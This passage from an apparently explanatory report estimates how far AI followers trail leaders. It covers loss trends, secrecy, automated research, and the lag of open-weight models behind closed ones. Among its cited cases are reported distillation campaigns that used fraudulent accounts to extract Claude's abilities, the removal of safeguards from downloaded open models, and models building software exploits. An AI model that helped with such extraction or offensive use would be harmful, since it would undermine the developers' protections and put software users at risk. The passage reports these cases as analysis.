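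A slow baseline also makes the factor of seven sensitive to small errors in measurement. If the loss had actually fallen by 0.044 a year before the break, the factor would be 3.5. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. That change came long before February 2026, so it could distort the old slope but would not explain the break. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

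Another explanation, which gw (2026) argues for in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, the company solved the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with computing power it had not yet been able to use. The fast decline in loss would end when this backlog ran out. Under a fixed lag, the gap in loss would widen for a while, then shrink once followers had made the same gains.

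The broader measures have not shown a matching break in trend. The Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note from 5 December on why OpenAI's loss departs from its trend while the ECI and METR's own capability index do not. The note tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. A model that predicts text much better may not yet gain as much from thinking for longer. Until the general indexes also depart from their trends, the ECI's 14 points a year is a better guide than the loss curve to how much capability a month's lag represents.

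Loss is also hard to compare between companies. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, shows Anthropic's curve, which falls over time as OpenAI's does. But a model's loss depends on the text used for the test and on how the developer splits that text into tokens. Subtracting Anthropic's loss from OpenAI's would give a meaningful gap only if both companies measured loss in the same way.

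## Whether the lag itself lasts when progress speeds up

When AI progress speeds up, the follower's lag behind the leader may stay the same. It may also shrink because the same advances help both sides, or grow because only the leader has them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, got this wrong in 2019 and later corrected himself. He had argued that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI arrived gradually, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a great power that got 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of between four months and three years would give the same advantage, and technology projects often have leads that long.

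He then had to explain how a project could keep such a lead for several years. In his model, projects discover ideas and choose whether to publish them or keep them secret. The more ideas a project can use, the faster it finds new ones. Every project can use the published ideas, so the one with the most secrets has the most ideas in total and pulls further ahead of the second-place project.

A few months later Kokotajlo noticed that he had modeled the lead as a number of secret ideas, although his argument depended on how long the lead was in time. If everyone starts discovering ideas ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secrets to stay the same number of years ahead.

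Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but if the first car entered the ramp three seconds before the second, it is still three seconds ahead on the highway. This case represents projects that keep all their ideas to themselves. If 90 percent of the first car's acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars, the distance between them grows only slightly and the time between them shrinks dramatically. The wind represents published discoveries, which he thought would account for most of even the leading project's progress.

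### Three ways to speed up

Suppose the leader has 100 ideas and the follower has 10, and each finds 30 new ones a year. The leader is 90 ideas ahead, which is a lag of three years. If research then becomes ten times as fast, at 300 ideas a year, the effect on the lag depends on who speeds up and when.

If every project speeds up once it has 100 ideas, the leader speeds up now and the follower in three years. By then the leader has 1,000 ideas and the follower has 100. The gap has grown to 900 ideas, but the lag is still three years.

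If a shared advance speeds up both projects today, the gap stays at 90 ideas. At the new pace, 90 ideas take only 0.3 years to find, so the lag falls to less than four months.

If only the leader speeds up, it has 400 ideas after one year and the follower has 40. The gap is 360 ideas, and the follower will need 12 years to find that many at its own pace. But the leader had 40 ideas three years ago, so the backward-looking lag is still three years.

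| Who speeds up | Gap after one year | Backward-looking lag after one year | Forward-looking lag after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side on reaching 100 ideas | 360 ideas | 3 years | 3 years |
| Both sides at once | 90 ideas | 0.3 years | 0.3 years |
| Only the leader | 360 ideas | 3 years | 12 years |

The first and last rows differ only in the forward-looking lag, which nobody can observe at the time. The two histories are identical for the first three years. They diverge when the follower reaches 100 ideas and either speeds up or doesn't. If it doesn't, the backward-looking lag starts to rise by almost 11 months a year.

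The usual way of measuring a lead therefore detects a breakaway late. If American models broke away today from Chinese models seven months behind them, the measured lag would stay at seven months for the next seven months. The capability gap would widen immediately, so measuring it would reveal the breakaway sooner, provided the leader releases its new models and the tests are hard enough to register the difference. But a wider gap alone can't show whether the follower will speed up later.

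Real projects use both shared and private ideas. Suppose the leader gains 300 ideas a year, of which 270 are published and 30 are its own discoveries. The follower gains the same 270 and finds 20 of its own. After a year the gap has grown from 90 ideas to 100, but the lag has fallen from three years to four months. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such rapid progress would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

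### How long a secret lasts

Whether the lag shrinks as progress speeds up depends partly on how long AI developers' ideas stay secret. If rivals learn of every idea one year after its discovery, a leader that goes from finding 30 ideas a year to finding 300 will eventually hold 300 secrets at any time instead of 30, but its rivals will still be a year behind. The lag would shrink only if ideas spread faster as research sped up.

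Published papers reach everyone at once, but the leading companies now publish much less about their best models than they did in 2019. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little as research accelerated, because the companies would still be made up of people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. After correcting his argument, Kokotajlo still thought slow leaks would help a leader, but he was unsure whether they would outweigh the effect of shared progress.

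Over decades, secrecy has usually failed. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a short article from RAND, gives Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors as examples of dominance that imitation gradually reduced. A lead in AI might only have to last a few years, or even months, so these examples are little evidence of whether a company could keep its secrets long enough.

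Staff who change employers also carry ideas with them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there. Job moves therefore probably spread ideas faster among American companies than from the United States to China.

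A follower can also learn from a rival's success without knowing its secrets. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* suggests that catching up may be easier than leading because the frontier shows followers which directions are worth pursuing. If so, each success by the leader saves the follower some failed experiments, and a faster leader saves it more.

### How much distillation helps

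Distillation can start on the day the leader releases a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract abilities from its Claude models. It counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

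Followers can do more than copy a leading model's answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning, and write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Followers that learn in these ways get better training data and rewards whenever the leader releases a better model, so their pace rises soon after the leader's and the lag stays short.

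Observers disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Anthropic says that the three companies' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and uses this to defend export controls on chips. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that the effect is overstated. Beren considers outputs from a frontier model an efficient way to start teaching a new model step-by-step reasoning, but far from the main source of Chinese progress, and argues that losing them would not slow that progress much.

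The disagreement is partly about what counts as distillation. Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the original technique trained one model to match the probabilities another assigned to every possible output. The word now usually means training on text that a stronger model wrote, which Lambert thinks is better called synthetic data.

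The number of exchanges doesn't settle the question. Even if each one produced 5,000 tokens, 16 million would come to 80 billion tokens, about half a percent of the text Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B. But later stages of training use far less text than the first, so a small amount of good material can have a large effect on them. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges, so it is hard to attribute much of its progress to this campaign. The count also leaves out anything Anthropic failed to detect and anything taken from other companies' models.

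A more indirect test looks at skills that are hard to copy. American companies block many requests for help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, so rivals can't easily distill those abilities. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that GLM-5.2 was close to Claude Opus 4.8 on many of the coding tests its developer reported, but only level with the much older Opus 4.5 in AISI's simulated network attacks. We would expect this gap if distillation explained much of GLM-5.2's coding ability, but also if Z.ai had concentrated on popular coding tests, and results from one model aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

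Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would temporarily set back some Chinese developers. Independent developers would suffer most, while large technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data. Developers could also distill from open-weight models instead. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best of these are now strong enough to make access to Claude or GPT unnecessary.

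American companies learn from Chinese models too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its model Inkling. Learning from a model months behind the frontier can help a developer reach that model's level, but it is less useful for closing the rest of the gap. Distillation from closed models therefore probably shortens the lag, though nobody has shown by how many months.

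### Can a leader afford to keep its ideas to itself?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected to Kokotajlo's 2019 argument on economic grounds. A project has to buy chips, energy and other companies' technology. Companies that sell their inventions can spend the proceeds on developing more, so a project that hoards its inventions will fall behind them. If AI made the economy grow very fast, this would happen quickly, because investors rich enough to fund the project one year would be poor compared with its competitors a few years later.

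Kokotajlo replied that this was true only in the long run. At the time, DeepMind had never made a profit and cost its parent company about a billion dollars a year. Investors might accept several years of losses for a chance at something far more valuable than ordinary sales. A government could accept such losses more easily, since it could tax the growing economy to pay for a secret project. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead of the others in this way, but did not think a company could.

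A company can avoid some of this problem by selling a product while keeping most of its methods secret. Google has long done this with its search engine, and developers of closed models do it too. They earn the income that Christiano thought a hoarder would lack.

But followers can also learn from a model's answers, as the campaigns against Claude show. A leader that holds back its best model loses sales but may lengthen its lead, because followers can't learn from that model. Christiano's objection therefore applies mainly to complete secrecy, since a leader can compromise by selling a weaker model than the one it uses itself.

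### When followers can't use what they learn

Followers may lack the computing power to benefit from an idea even after they learn it, since some methods help more in larger training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few such methods may account for much of the measured efficiency gain. Published research can therefore speed up both leaders and followers and still widen the gap between them.

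The same article suggests that most software progress may come from better training data. That would be more encouraging for followers, who can buy data or have other models generate it. Chip controls would do more to preserve a lead that depends on large training runs than one that depends on data.

A follower with less computing power could make up for it by finding better methods of its own, but Epoch AI doubts this will happen regularly. Developers with the most computing power also tend to attract the best researchers, and companies such as OpenAI and Google produced many of the most notable innovations, including modern language models and reasoning models. If this continues, followers will mostly copy methods their leaders have already had time to exploit.

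### When AI does the research

The clearest way for a leader to speed up alone would be to use its best models for AI research before anyone else has them. Better models would produce better methods, which would produce better models. If this loop makes progress accelerate rapidly, the result is called an intelligence explosion.

*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes explosions by what the AI systems improve. In the first type they improve only software, in the second they also improve chip design, and in the third they improve chip production as well. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, because a developer could run it on chips it already owned. They expect an explosion that includes chip production to spread power more widely, because it would need factories and suppliers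 in many countries.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gave a 60 percent chance that the first type would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and a 20 percent chance that it would fit more than ten years. They called their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

Even an explosion at these speeds does not necessarily change the lag. If the leader makes three years of ordinary progress in a year and the follower starts the same process six months later, the capability gap grows to a year and a half of ordinary progress. At ten years of progress per year, it grows to five. The lag stays at six months throughout, so the follower reaches the limits of what better software can do six months after the leader.

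If the leader's explosion were very fast, it could end before the follower's began. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, gives the example of research that suddenly becomes 100 times as fast. At that speed, research would use up five to ten years of possible progress in about 18 to 37 days and then slow down. A follower six months behind would then trail by the full five to ten years of progress for around five months. The lead would be temporary, and its importance would depend on what the leader did in those months.

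*AI 2027* also makes some of the most specific assumptions about how leads might change. Its fictional American company, OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026. In July 2027 the other American companies release models nearly as capable as the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. By August DeepCent is only two months behind, largely because Chinese spies have stolen the weights of one OpenBrain model and learned the design of the next.

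The scenario measures the effect of automated research with a multiplier, which is the number of weeks of ordinary progress in methods that a company makes in one week. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, so DeepCent's six-month lag in the middle of that year represents about nine months of ordinary progress. The multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027 and 25 in August. If it rises steadily between those dates, DeepCent's two-month lag in August represents about 35 months of ordinary progress, almost four times as much as in mid-2026.

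DeepCent's multiplier is only 10, mainly because it has 10 percent of the world's computing power, compared with OpenBrain's 20 percent. At that pace it would need three and a half months to reach OpenBrain's August level, so it is already further behind than the two-month figure suggests. *AI 2027* projects that the lead will grow from then on, partly because the Americans have caught the last Chinese spy. These numbers are assumptions in a story, not evidence that automated research will have this effect, but they illustrate how theft can shorten the measured lag while automation widens the gap.

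Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a longer RAND report, used a mathematical model to study when a lead would reinforce itself. If nothing else affects it, the technology gap in the model changes each year by

λ × gap.

A negative λ means followers catch up through imitation. At −0.14, for example, the gap halves every five years. A positive λ means the leader uses its better AI to improve AI faster, and at 0.5 the gap doubles in about 17 months. The gap is measured in logarithms, so each doubling squares the ratio between the two sides' technology.

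Sytsma chose 0.5 as the highest value by starting from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, or 1.4 a year in logarithms. Automated research might make this four times as fast, an increase of three times the original pace. Sytsma assumed that half of the increase matters for the quality of technology and that a quarter remains with the leader after rivals have copied what they can:

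λ = 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53.

Most of the dispute over leads is about the first number in this product. If followers quickly learned everything, that number would be zero and automated research would not widen the gap. The calculation also starts from a constant advantage in speed, which would add the same amount to the gap each year, but in the model the gap compounds.

About 20 percent of Sytsma's simulations ended in convergence. Of the simulations in which the leader's income grew to 100 times the follower's within 20 years, 96 percent had a positive λ. Sytsma drew λ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so five-eighths of the simulations included self-reinforcing research from the start, and these shares aren't real-world probabilities. The results show that the outcome depends heavily on λ, but they don't provide an estimate of its value.

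A follower could also benefit from the leader's automated research. Parker Whitfill imagines that OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A rival could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid to develop the earlier models. OpenAI could try to stop customers from using GPT-8 this way, but Whitfill thinks it would more likely keep its best models inside the company. Automated research gives the leader a lasting advantage only to the extent that rivals can't use an equally good automated researcher.

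### Which kind of speed-up has happened so far?

The first reasoning models sped up progress for both US and Chinese developers. DeepSeek had one about four months after OpenAI. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates that OpenAI has since been gaining 14.3 ECI points a year, Moonshot 13.8 and Z.ai 16.2.

It is harder to tell whether followers sped up at the same stage as the leader or benefited from shared progress. China's lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, and was between about three and seven months on the dates compared earlier from January 2025 onward. Shared progress would shorten the lag after a general acceleration. But GPT-4's unusual strength had lengthened the 14-month lag, and the lag also rose during 2025. Both explanations are probably partly right.

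Early automation of research has not clearly let one company pull far ahead of the others either. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes Anthropic's Claude Code as the almost undisputed leader among the coding tools that were speeding up AI research. Within a couple of months, OpenAI had narrowed the gap by improving its own tool, Codex, and releasing a new model, GPT-5.5.

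Anthropic is the best candidate for a leader that has recently sped up while its followers have not. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates its recent pace at 25 ECI points a year, or 18.1 without Mythos Preview. At the estimated rates for both companies, Anthropic's lead over Moonshot would grow by about 11 points a year, or 4 using the lower estimate for Anthropic. The evidence for a lasting change of pace is weak because a single model accounts for the difference between the two estimates.

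Kimi K3 scored higher than any American model released before 2026, so Moonshot has now passed the level at which Anthropic appears to have sped up. If Moonshot's scores also start rising by 20 or more points a year, Anthropic's faster pace was a stage that followers also reach, but later. If Moonshot continues at about 14 points a year while Anthropic keeps its pace, the backward-looking lag will start to grow.

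## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

More researchers have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones than have measured any other lead in AI. Their estimates since late 2025 range from about two to ten months. Most of that spread comes from which tests researchers use and how they decide when an open model has caught up.

### The gap before 2026

The gap nearly closed in the summer of 2024. In Epoch AI's tests, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B answered 51 percent of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 56 percent, each with a standard error of about 3 points. By December, OpenAI's o1 led the best downloadable model, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on the same test and by 29 points on the competition problems of MATH Level 5. DeepSeek's R1 closed much of that gap a few weeks later.

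In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in capability was 7 ECI points, with an interval from 0 to 14.

These averages depend on a generous treatment of ties. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower than the closed model's. By this rule, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126. Llama 3.1-405B was the first open model to score higher than GPT-4, after 16 months. It scored about 2 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch rated the two as level, so by Epoch's count the gap disappeared until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

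Epoch also averaged the lag over capability scores instead of over days, measuring how long open models took to reach each score and weighting every score equally. The wait for an open model to match GPT-4 lasted for much of the period, but it counted only for the few points it covered.

Epoch suspected that the gap at the time was smaller than it looked, because some recent open models had too few test results to be scored. For example, it expected OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to beat DeepSeek's updated R1. In later scores, gpt-oss-120b is slightly below the updated R1, but a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B is almost 3 points above R1.

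In December 2025, AISI used other groups' data to estimate that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to eight months, and reported that the gap had narrowed over the previous two years.

### How ties shorten the lag

For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Each day's lag is the time from that date to the day itself, and the lags averaged four months. This average measures how long closed models had been clearly ahead of the best open-weight model.

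The meaning of "clearly" depends on the 5 percent rule described earlier, which can count an open model as tied even if it usually loses. A simpler rule with a fixed tolerance shows how much this choice matters. On 1 May 2026, the best open model was Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points, and the best closed model was GPT-5.5 Pro, with 159.4.

| Shortfall that still counts as a tie | First closed model ahead of Kimi K2.6 | Lag on 1 May 2026 |
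|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | 5.4 months |
| 2 points | GPT-5.2 (11 December 2025) | 4.6 months |
| 3 points | GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February 2026) | 2.8 months |

Kimi K2.6 trails the frontier by 7.8 points in every row. A tolerance of 3 points, which is no more than the usual error in these scores, cuts the lag almost in half.

Epoch's own average lag also grows, from four months to six, if the open model has to score higher. At 14 points a year, the extra two months equal 2.3 points of progress, so the 5 percent rule worked roughly like a 2.3-point tolerance. Adding that to the 4.7 points of progress made in four months gives 7 points, close to the 8-point gap that Epoch reported.

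A rule based on statistical significance also finds more ties when the scores are noisier, which shortens the measured lag. Better measurement could therefore make open models appear to fall further behind even if the models had not changed.

Epoch has since replaced the method behind its scores. According to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. The 90 percent interval for Kimi K2.6 was 11 points wide in the May scores and 3 points wide in the September scores. Much of the old width was error common to all models, which the comparison of paired samples already canceled out, so the tolerance has probably not shrunk nearly as much. But the change in method alone might still make a new estimate under the same 5 percent rule differ from the old one.

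Six months is the better estimate of how far open models trailed closed ones in early 2026. The four-month figure is useful for judging how long closed models have had a lead that the data can establish.

### Longer lags on private tests

Developers can train on a benchmark whose questions are public, either by accident, when the questions turn up in text collected from the web, or on purpose, by building practice tasks that closely resemble the test. Keeping the questions private makes both harder.

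In May 2026, threshold clocks showed open models trailing closed ones by 8 to 10 months on eight private benchmarks and by 4 to 6 months on nine public ones, based on about 110 measurements in total. In both groups the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The two groups share no benchmarks, so the matching trends are some evidence that the growth is real.

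Threshold clocks often give longer lags than nearest matches, which may be why even the public figure is a little longer than Epoch's four months. The public and private tests used the same method, so the method can't explain the difference between them.

Training to the test is the most obvious explanation. Epoch AI considers it plausible that open developers work harder than closed ones to raise their public benchmark scores, and warns that its own estimate of the lag may therefore be too short. Private tests could have the same problem to a lesser degree, because developers can practice on similar tasks without seeing the actual questions. The lag on real work might then be longer than on any of these benchmarks.

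The main alternative explanation is that outside hosting companies may run open models with bugs or poor settings, which would lower the models' scores and lengthen the measured lag. To keep their questions secret, owners of private benchmarks often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and use hosts that promise not to store the data. Small drops in score caused by poor hosting are hard to detect.

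Losses from poor hosting would have to be fairly large to explain the whole difference. Four months of frontier progress is about 4.7 ECI points. On WeirdML, whose scores rise slowly with ability, a model that would score 50 percent when hosted properly would have to drop to 41 percent to look that much weaker. On ARC-AGI it would have to drop to 27 percent. A tester who tried several hosts would have a good chance of noticing losses this large, so poor hosting more likely explains part of the difference than all of it.

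Open models trailed furthest on reasoning tests, and all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so the type of task may matter as well as the secrecy. Some private tests were also not entirely private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and the owners of ARC-AGI had to send its questions to closed models through the developers' services. If this helped closed models, they crossed thresholds earlier than they should have, and the measured lag is too long. Several public benchmarks rely on developers' self-reported scores.

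AISI's tests are a useful check because it writes its own security tasks and also used outside hosts for the open models. It found lags of four to seven months, closer to the figure from public tests than to the one from private tests. But it tested only two open models in one field, and it believes its setup slightly underestimated what they could do. The evidence that public tests make open models look better than they are is fairly good, but the four-month difference between the public and private figures could easily be too large.

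### Is the time to catch up halving?

The most optimistic trend for open models comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras and conclude that open models have taken half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before.

They chose new tests for each era. For the first, from 2022 to 2024, they used four simple tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and short programs. For the reasoning era that followed, they used harder tests such as AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of obscure expert questions. For the present era, they used long tasks in software engineering, web research and customer service for a bank. Within each era, they set the best result on every test to 100, scaled the other results to match, and took the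 average.

The lag in each era runs from the release of its first leading closed model to the release of an open model that scores higher. For the first era, Cloutier and colleagues measure a lag of about 17 months, from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI began selling to developers in March 2023, to Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024. In the reasoning era the lag was 8.5 months, from o1-preview in September 2024 to DeepSeek's updated R1 in May 2025. In the present era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on these tests, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

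The trend largely disappears when the ECI, which puts old and new tests on one continuous scale, is used to measure how long open models took to catch up with the same closed models. The right-hand column uses Epoch AI's September scores and counts an open model as having caught up only if it scores higher.

| Closed model that starts the clock | Months to catch up on SemiAnalysis's tests | Months to catch up on the ECI |
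|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 17 | less than 5 |
| o1-preview | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 7.1 |

The ECI and SemiAnalysis's tests disagree most about GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the ECI, Meta's Llama 2-70B had matched the June 2023 version by July 2023. On SemiAnalysis's tests, Llama 2-70B scored 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. The ECI result is uncertain, because both scores have uncertainty intervals more than 10 points wide and a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 5 points higher. But the halving trend is based on three eras, and the first lag changes from 17 months to less than 5 with a different set of tests.

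The measured lag behind o1-preview varies just as much. Open models took 4.3 months to pass it on the ECI and 8.5 months on SemiAnalysis's tests. On WeirdML, open models had not caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning models after 11 months.

Resetting the tests also drops some of the slowest catch-ups. Suppose a leader releases one model in January and a much better one in April. An open model passes the first in June, but none passes the second until the following April. If a new era of tests begins in December, the record includes the five-month catch-up but omits the one that took a year.

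OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, before SemiAnalysis's new era began in November. On the ECI, no open model passed o3 until Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, after 9.4 months, and none passed GPT-5 until GLM-5.1 in April, after 8 months. Both waits were longer than the one for o1-preview, but the SemiAnalysis trend includes neither because it measures lags only from the first models of an era.

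Scaling scores can also change which model appears to be ahead. Suppose a closed model scores 80 and 20 percent on two tests and an open model scores 60 and 40, so their plain averages are equal. If 80 and 40 are the best scores on the two tests and each is rescaled to 100, the closed model's scores become 100 and 50 and the open model's become 75 and 100, which puts the open model more than 12 points ahead on average. For the same reason, gaps in points aren't comparable between eras, so the fall from 35.8 points at the start of the first era to 12.1 at the start of the second does not by itself show that open models had become better at keeping up with closed ones.

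Cloutier and colleagues reasonably argue for changing the tests, because old ones become saturated and a test of school mathematics can't measure how well a model works as a software engineer. The ECI adds new tests without starting a new scale, but it may not reflect a new skill until enough benchmarks cover it.

Their work also avoids the hosting problem, since they ran most of the tests themselves and served the open models with the developers' recommended settings. Training to the test could still affect their results. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their combined score, but they prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because of Anthropic's tools and partly because public benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real tasks.

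Even if the time to catch up is halving, the leaders now advance further in a given time. By SemiAnalysis's count, the leading developers released a model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 in the second and every 51 in the third. Dividing each era's catch-up time by its average release interval gives lags of 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 releases. An open developer that passes the first model of an era is therefore about as many releases behind as it would have been in 2024.

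### Security and furniture

Governments have studied the lag most closely in computer security, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. In July 2026, AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

The shorter figure fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4 Pro, the other open model in the study. On short tasks, V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, V4 Pro made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was nearly seven months older and had not been at the security frontier even when it came out, so V4 Pro's lag on long attacks was probably more than seven months. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because a step was too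 hard or because they lost track of a long plan. AISI also treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did not clearly shorten the lag. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that it was the best open model on Epoch's security index, matching the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Epoch's tests differ from AISI's, so the two estimates can't establish that the lag grew between July and October.

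Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in late September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software by itself, an ability they had first seen in Claude Mythos Preview five months before. GLM-5.3 could have the same kind of ability and still score below Mythos Preview. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and had an interest in stressing the danger of GLM-5.3. But Epoch AI separately found that the model could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

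A study by Lyptus Research measured the lag with time horizons. The Decoder reports that open models were about 5.7 months behind on the study's 291 security tasks. Horizons on these tasks have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model could.

The computation allowed per task mattered even more. When the researchers raised the limit for GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens to ten million, its horizon grew from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the recent pace of progress, that increase would take about ten months. A comparison that gave closed models higher token limits could therefore more than double the measured lag. AISI gave open and closed models the same limit, and found the same matches when it raised that limit twentyfold on a larger set of tasks.

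Open models also trail by about seven months on reasoning about furniture assembly, a very different skill. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* includes a test of this skill based on 60 photos from three IKEA builds. The best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. If closed models improved steadily over that time, a seven-month lag corresponds to about 36 percentage points. The sample is small, so the exact lag is uncertain, but the result suggests that the longer lags aren't confined to security.

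Some open-weight models are small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models of this size matched the frontier's performance within a year. Someone running a model at home therefore faces a longer lag than a company that can rent enough chips to run the largest open models.

### The newest estimate

Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open model was about three months behind closed models on 3 December 2026. The paper uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps models from different years on one scale. It measures each lag from the day a public closed model first scored at least as high as the open model to the day the open model's weights became available.

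Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. No better open model appeared in the next 29 days, so the lag grew to 93 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag is short, but the lag did not fall steadily across earlier releases. Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

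These release-day figures are closer to Epoch's than they seem. If a new open leader appears every 100 days and is always 64 days behind on arrival, its lag grows to 164 days before the next one replaces it, and the lag averages 114 days, or 3.7 months. Raschka's nearest matches also tend to understate the lag, and they don't show how open models do on private tests.

The table lists the main estimates by date. The ECI and the Progress Index each combine many tests. A dash means the rule is unknown.

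| Estimate | Date | Type of test | When an open model has caught up | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General (ECI) | Not significantly worse | 3.5 |
| AISI | December 2025 | Other groups' data | – | 4–8 |
| Lyptus Research | 2026 | Security, 291 tasks | – | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General (ECI) | Wins in 5% of samples | 4 |
| Epoch AI, strict rule | May 2026 | General (ECI) | Higher score | 6 |
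| Threshold clocks | May 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | Crosses the same threshold | 4–6 |
| Threshold clocks | May 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | Crosses the same threshold | 8–10 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Security, its own tests | Similar performance | 4–7 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 only | July 2026 | General | Similar performance | 6 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Long tasks for agents | Beats the era's first leading models | 4.8–6 |
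| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | – | 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Security index | Same level as an earlier frontier | 6–7 |
| Raschka, on release | November 2026 | General (Progress Index) | Weights public, score matched | 2.1 |
| Raschka, a month later | December 2026 | General (Progress Index) | Weights public, score matched | 3.1 |

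## How far apart the leading countries and companies are

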